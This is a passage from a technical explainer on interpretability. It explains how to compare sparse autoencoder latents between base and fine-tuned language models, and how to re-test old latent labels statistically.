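| Frozen dictionary on two models | latents near a threshold | the original model with small random changes to its activations |
| Fine-tuned dictionary and its original | directions that turn during further training | the same extra training on the original model |
| Separately trained dictionaries | which latents each run finds | two runs on the original model |

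Suppose 42 percent of latents match between two runs on the base model, and 38 percent match between a base dictionary and a separately trained chat dictionary. The second match rate is about nine tenths of the first, so most of the mismatch comes from training the dictionaries separately. The 62 percent of latents without a match are therefore not a measure of how many of the model's concepts fine-tuning replaced.

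### Testing an old label on the new model

Chopra's study also illustrates the risk of trusting old labels. Chopra pushed activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, recorded which latents switched most often, and had a language model sort those latents' published descriptions into categories. At layer 22, code was the largest category after fine-tuning on either mathematics or judging sentences, though neither task involves programming. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning reuses code latents as general scaffolding.

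For the sentence task, however, the 40 percent that were code latents is only 4 out of 10 latents. The descriptions also came from other text and from the model before fine-tuning. Some of these latents may respond to brackets or prompt layout, and may have been labeled as code only because code was the most common example in the text used to label them.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard test of a label, which can also be used on the fine-tuned model. As in the Group-SAE experiments, a language model uses the label to predict where the latent is active. Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent, and their labels scored 0.72 on average. A score of 0.7 on the fine-tuned model therefore doesn't indicate a problem unless the same label scored much higher before fine-tuning.

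To re-score an old label, a researcher would collect passages of the kind the new model will process, run them through both models, and score the label separately on each:

| Score on the old model | Score on the new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the label still predicts when the latent is active |
| high | low | fine-tuning changed when the latent is active |
| low | low | the label doesn't suit this kind of text, with or without fine-tuning |

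Unless the old model is also tested on the new text, the low score of a label that never worked on conversations would look like an effect of chat training. If the score has dropped from the old model to the new one, a new description written from the new model's examples can show whether the latent now has another clear meaning. If that description also scores badly, the latent may no longer have a clear meaning.

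A small drop in a label's score is weak evidence that the latent's meaning has changed. If the score is the share of correct predictions, a label that scores 0.8 on 200 passages has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.04. Among 1,000 unchanged labels, roughly 25 would drop by 0.08 or more by chance. Repeating the test on new passages for the labels that dropped would remove most of these false alarms.

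Which passages are chosen also affects what the test can find. If a latent for bombs now responds to all harmful requests, many of its active passages will no longer fit the label, and the score will fall. If it now responds only to requests for instructions and ignores news reports about bombs, the score may hardly change, because randomly chosen inactive passages will seldom mention bombs. Having a language model write passages that fit the label, and checking how many activate the latent, would reveal this narrower meaning. The test works best when it includes weak activations as well as the strongest, since a latent's top examples can stay the same while the rest change.

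None of these scores measures how the latent affects the output. In the backtracking study, a label describing when the direction is active could have scored equally well on both models. A label meant to describe an effect needs a separate test, such as strengthening the latent by the same amount in each model and comparing the models' outputs.
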